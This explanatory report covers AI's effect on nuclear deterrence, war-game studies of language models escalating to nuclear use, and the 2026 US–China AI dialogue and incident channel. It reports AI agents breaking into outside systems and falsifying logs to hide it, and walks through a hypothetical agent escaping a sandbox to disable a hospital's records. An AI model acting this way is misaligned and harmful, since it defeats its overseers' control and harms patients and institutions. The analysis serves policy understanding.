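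He concludes that a country with AGI could become much richer and fight better with conventional weapons, but still couldn't conquer a nuclear power or force it to give up something vital. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. His one large exception is mind control. If an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run the nuclear forces, he is not sure what anyone could do, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be the most urgent problem.

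This is a strong argument against confident claims of a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear state. It is strongest for states with large, well-hidden forces and weaker for a country with a few dozen missiles, which has less room for error. Random choices also hide plans better than they hide objects. A submarine captain can make a route unpredictable by flipping a coin, but an enemy that can hear the submarine does not need to predict its route.

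### When fear is enough

Fearon's argument is about what an attack could achieve, but Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. Brundage likewise warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

A small change to Tan's formula shows how this could happen. The formula assumes that a state which waits is safe. Suppose instead that the state sees a chance q that the enemy will strike first, and that such a strike would also cost it D. Waiting is then worth −q × D, while striking is worth −(1 − π) × D if the state has nothing to gain. The state does better by striking whenever 1 − π is less than q. If it sees a 70 per cent chance of disarming the enemy and a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, it expects to lose 300 by striking and 400 by waiting. The enemy can reason the same way, so each side's fear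 of attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in mutual fear during a crisis. He also admits that states may protect their deterrents in risky ways. A frightened government might, for example, prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. That would save its silo missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous. Submarines are safer because their crews can wait, as long as the government still trusts that the enemy cannot find the submarines.

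### What the nuclear powers are doing

American plans for missile defence have become much more ambitious. The United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack, chiefly from North Korea, and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, including interceptors in space, that would also defend against missiles from "peer" adversaries. He later named it the Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. China and Russia called the project destabilising in a joint statement that May. Fearon's objections suggest that it will not make the United States invulnerable, but Chinese planners may not want to rely on that.

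China is expanding its nuclear force quickly. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos and is improving its ability to launch on warning. Russia's stockpile of more than 4,000 warheads has grown much less, but Russia has added new delivery systems. In October 2025, Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

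AI explains little of the current nuclear competition. China's missile silos became public in 2021, before the boom in language models, and Russia has objected to American missile defence for decades. AI could still make the competition worse by giving each side new reasons to doubt that its weapons would survive an attack.

There is little public evidence about AI inside nuclear command. In 2024 and 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that his command was exploring AI to help people analyze information faster and make decisions, but that AI must never make those decisions itself. His statements show that the command intends to use AI for decision support, but not how far any system has progressed. China and Russia disclose even less. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert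 at Princeton, says major powers already use AI in war games but its role in real military decisions is uncertain. Claims that AI can track submarines reliably, or that a government has let it order a launch, remain speculation.

### Who has promised human control

The nearest precedent for an automated launch is the Soviet "Perimeter" system, often called the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker received the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered removing the officers but apparently kept them.

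Perimeter was also meant to make a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it had less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states might want something similar, and those states are also the most afraid of a disarming strike.

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by all the nuclear powers except North Korea and Israel. It was reviewed in July 2026, before Trump and Xi reached their own understanding that November.

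| State | Position on human control |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (reaffirmed May 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control "at all times" (2022) |
| France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, noted again in 2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
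| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (2026) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and endorsed a 2024 summit document on it |

The American and French wording on human control covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that reaches a leader, while the Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a government could change the software after inspectors left.

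### What a pledge leaves open

A leader can keep all these promises and still do what a machine recommends. Software might identify a missile launch, estimate where the missiles will land and rank the possible responses before anyone wakes the president. Wellerstein (2020) notes that in nearly every nuclear state, one person has the authority to order a launch. That person might have ten minutes and no independent way to check the analysis.

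In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could doubt the computer because its message was crude. An AI system that combined several sources and gave a fluent explanation might be right more often, but an officer would find it harder to overrule when it was wrong.

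Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it detects every attack and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, while the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 a day. Then only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 100 a day during a crisis, about 91 per cent are real. The right response to the same alarm therefore depends on a political judgement about how likely the enemy is to attack, which sensors do not measure.

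AI could also reduce the danger by spotting false alarms sooner, giving leaders more time. The benefit would disappear if commanders used that time to plan a faster launch. Zhao expects people to be most tempted to rely on AI when time is shortest, which is also when they are least able to check it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what advice they might give. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), tested five models. All of them escalated in ways hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

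*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear superpower. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more violent one.

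News reports of the results are hard to compare. Jacobs reports tactical nuclear use by at least one side in 95 per cent of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent. Payne's figures for the three models average 76 per cent when one counts each side of each game separately. His summary gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Jacobs's figure could also be correct, since it does not contradict the others.

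Models were far less violent in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

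Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one move in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese reasoning.

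GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its record shows how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

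The rows count different things, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found a similar effect in a border dispute between two nuclear states. The AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons, until the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, so they do not claim to know which feature of a game causes escalation.

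Few studies compare models with people. According to Payne, an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unknown whether experts would have threatened nuclear war more or less often than the models did in their scenarios.

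These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. A model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed, and players of any war game tend to act because that is the point of playing. Real leaders have allies, advisers and families, and can wait or ask for more information. Tangermann reports in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes* that Payne does not think anyone is realistically handing launch decisions to machines. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones Payne tested.

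The experiments are better evidence about how reliable machine advice is. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Military systems may behave differently because they use other instructions and classified data, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form that officials would use.

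## US–China talks on AI risk

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the dangers of AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments have started a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they have published no rules for using it. The only source for the most ambitious result, an understanding that humans will take part in major military decisions, is one American official.

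### One dialogue, two names

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that they exchanged views on the technology's risks and how to govern it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results "modest". Apart from the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

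In May the United States was mainly concerned about misuse. Anthropic had withheld a new model, Mythos, from public release because hackers might exploit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

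Officials held the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, led it. Both men presumably have their presidents' confidence, and they meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs could now end the AI talks too, and neither man commands armed forces.

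The United States and China made the dialogue official and added the incident channel at the Washington summit of 23–25 September. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
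| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House says both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China has confirmed neither claim, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference between the two accounts is probably harmless, but an official who took the term in its older sense of AI that far surpasses humans might conclude that the channel covers only systems that do not exist yet.

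The governments disagree more seriously about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese spokesman called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing it (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The disagreement matters little while officials only exchange information, but it would make any common rule hard to negotiate.

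In September the US and Chinese armed forces agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks*. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if an incident affected a warship or a radar network, though it is unclear how it would connect to that channel.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

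In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

It is uncertain whether officials held the promised November session. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the new board handling tariff cuts met by video on 13 November. But press accounts of the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, and of Bessent's interview the next day, mention no separate session on AI. Both governments may count the leaders' conversation on 19 November as the promised session.

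At that meeting, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

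The more specific promise comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Xi's published words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention military decisions.

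Even if Xi did agree, the promise may cover less than it seems. As with the nuclear pledges, an officer could stay "involved" and still approve whatever a machine recommends. That seems likely if commanders are in a hurry, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI partly to act faster than their enemies. The word "major" may also exclude the small drone clashes that could start an accidental war. Still, the 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, so this understanding would cover much more if both governments put it in writing.

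Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, and lists nothing on AI. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, so any result on AI would probably have to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

### Why the channel came in 2026

During 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies that ran them. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

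Australia is an American ally and could ask OpenAI for an explanation and might believe it. A Chinese ministry that found forged logs would be much more likely to suspect American intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

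This danger helps explain why American aims widened after May. Before the Washington summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Public alarm probably also contributed to the wider aims. Trump at first dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, but ChinaTechNews describes weeks of growing calls for regulation before the agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

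### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American laboratory lets its AI agents practise hacking in a network it believes is sealed. One agent gets out, breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Guangdong and shuts down its patient records system.

The hospital would probably notice first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked on 11–13 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, according to its August incident report.

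Companies in each country must then report incidents to their own government. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The United States has no federal law requiring AI laboratories to report an escaped agent. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office and usually within 15 days. Chinese officials could therefore spend days looking for an attacker while US officials did not know there had been an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

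If the laboratory did tell federal officials, those officials would have no agreed threshold for calling Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. The Guangdong case meets both tests, whereas a breach like the Australian one might meet only Triolo's. A low threshold would produce many calls and expose embarrassing lapses, while a high one would keep the channel for emergencies but the victim might decide that it was under attack before it received a call.

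It is also unclear who would answer a call on the channel. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A duty officer could explain a software fault but could not order American warships to keep their distance while Beijing checked the explanation.

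Finally, Washington would have to decide what to disclose. Its official would say the break-in was an accident, but Beijing would know that an official covering for a real attack would say the same. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to hand over the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and any passwords it had stolen. These would help the hospital shut the agent out, but they would also show Beijing how a leading American model hacks. When the governments announced the channel, they did not make clear what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

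A warning would be much easier to believe if it reached the hospital before staff noticed anything, because a real attacker would rarely send one. The United States could make such early warnings more likely without China's agreement by requiring laboratories to monitor their AI agents and report escapes immediately. Bessent has said future sessions could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak.

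### What would make a promise believable

A government's explanation of an accident or promise of restraint is hard to believe if a liar would say the same thing. A costly signal is an action that a government with bad intentions would be much less willing to take. In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can accept an immediate loss, whatever happens later, for example by scrapping a useful weapon. It can also tie its hands so that breaking its word would do it more harm, for example by making a promise in public, where voters can punish a reversal.

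Patell and Guest's model in *Demonstrating Restraint* helps to show how much a signal must achieve. In the earlier example, a rival attacks if it thinks the chance that the leading state will exploit its dominance is above 20 per cent. Suppose China puts that chance at 40 per cent. The United States then takes a step that a restrained government would take nine times in ten and an aggressive one three times in ten. China should lower its estimate to

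(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

At 18 per cent, the estimate is just below the threshold, so China no longer attacks. If an aggressive government would take the step as often as a non-aggressive one, which might be true of a friendly speech, the estimate stays at 40 per cent.

Several kinds of restraint might pass this test. The American government could confine its largest training runs to declared sites, invite foreign observers to safety tests, or keep a model that excels at hacking out of military service. Congress could also pass laws limiting the use of AI. An aggressive government would dislike all of these, because each would reduce its speed, secrecy or freedom of action.

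Restraint's main weakness as a signal is that it reveals little about what a state would do after a breakthrough. A government gives up almost nothing by promising not to use powers it does not yet have, and its successor may not feel bound by the promise. Signals can also contradict each other. BIS announced its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Beijing could reasonably treat the rule as better evidence of American intentions than anything Trump said there.

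If the United States and China could verify compliance with an AI agreement, they would need to trust each other less. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose adding a secure processor to AI hardware to check that each chip follows agreed rules. A protective enclosure would guard against tampering. The device could then produce a signed statement that the chip had followed the rules, without revealing the model or the data.

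For example, the two countries might agree to declare every training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The secure processors would add up the operations across the cluster, and an inspector would learn that the run had passed the threshold but not what the company was training.

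The main weakness is that a government that holds the chips can spend months trying to defeat the protection in private, with its best engineers. Chips already in data centres also lack these devices, and neither country would readily trust a device that the other had designed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Petrie and colleagues propose making the design open, which would help, especially if each side could also take apart chips chosen at random.

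Even a perfect monitoring device in every data centre could not verify compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, because the software that controls whether a drone fires can run on a small chip inside the drone.

### What the Cold War agreements did and did not prevent

Berkowitz notes that some compare the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive.

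The best precedent for using a hotline after an AI accident comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft to help and used its hotline to Moscow to explain why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an American intervention in the war. The message was easy to believe because it came quickly and Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went, but Beijing could not watch an AI agent in the same way.

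The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with collisions and mock attacks between the US and Soviet navies. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, though the general improvement in US–Soviet relations during the early 1970s probably helped. The US–China channel on AI has no comparable list of forbidden acts.

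Neither agreement stopped governments from taking deliberate risks. In October 1973, ten years after the hotline opened, the United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert to discourage Soviet intervention in another Arab–Israeli war. In 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there. An AI channel could help two governments avoid a clash over a runaway agent if both wanted to, but it would not restrain a government that had decided to sabotage a rival's laboratory.

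### Whether close rivals can agree on more

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Each side may therefore see a proposed limit as an attempt to fix the outcome of the race. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expects no substantive change from summits, according to The Straits Times, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

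Supporters of the channel can accept all this, because governments build crisis channels for use with rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline only eight months after coming close to nuclear war. McGuire himself says dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University recommends that the two countries start by discussing how each sees those risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

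A harder objection is that Beijing might refuse to use crisis channels when they are most needed. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority. Beijing suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists think such channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

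Beijing has more reason to answer a call from Washington about an AI accident than about an American surveillance flight, because an AI accident could begin in either country. Chinese companies also build agents, and Bessent already complains that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company, Chinese officials would need someone in Washington to answer their call and believe that it was an accident.
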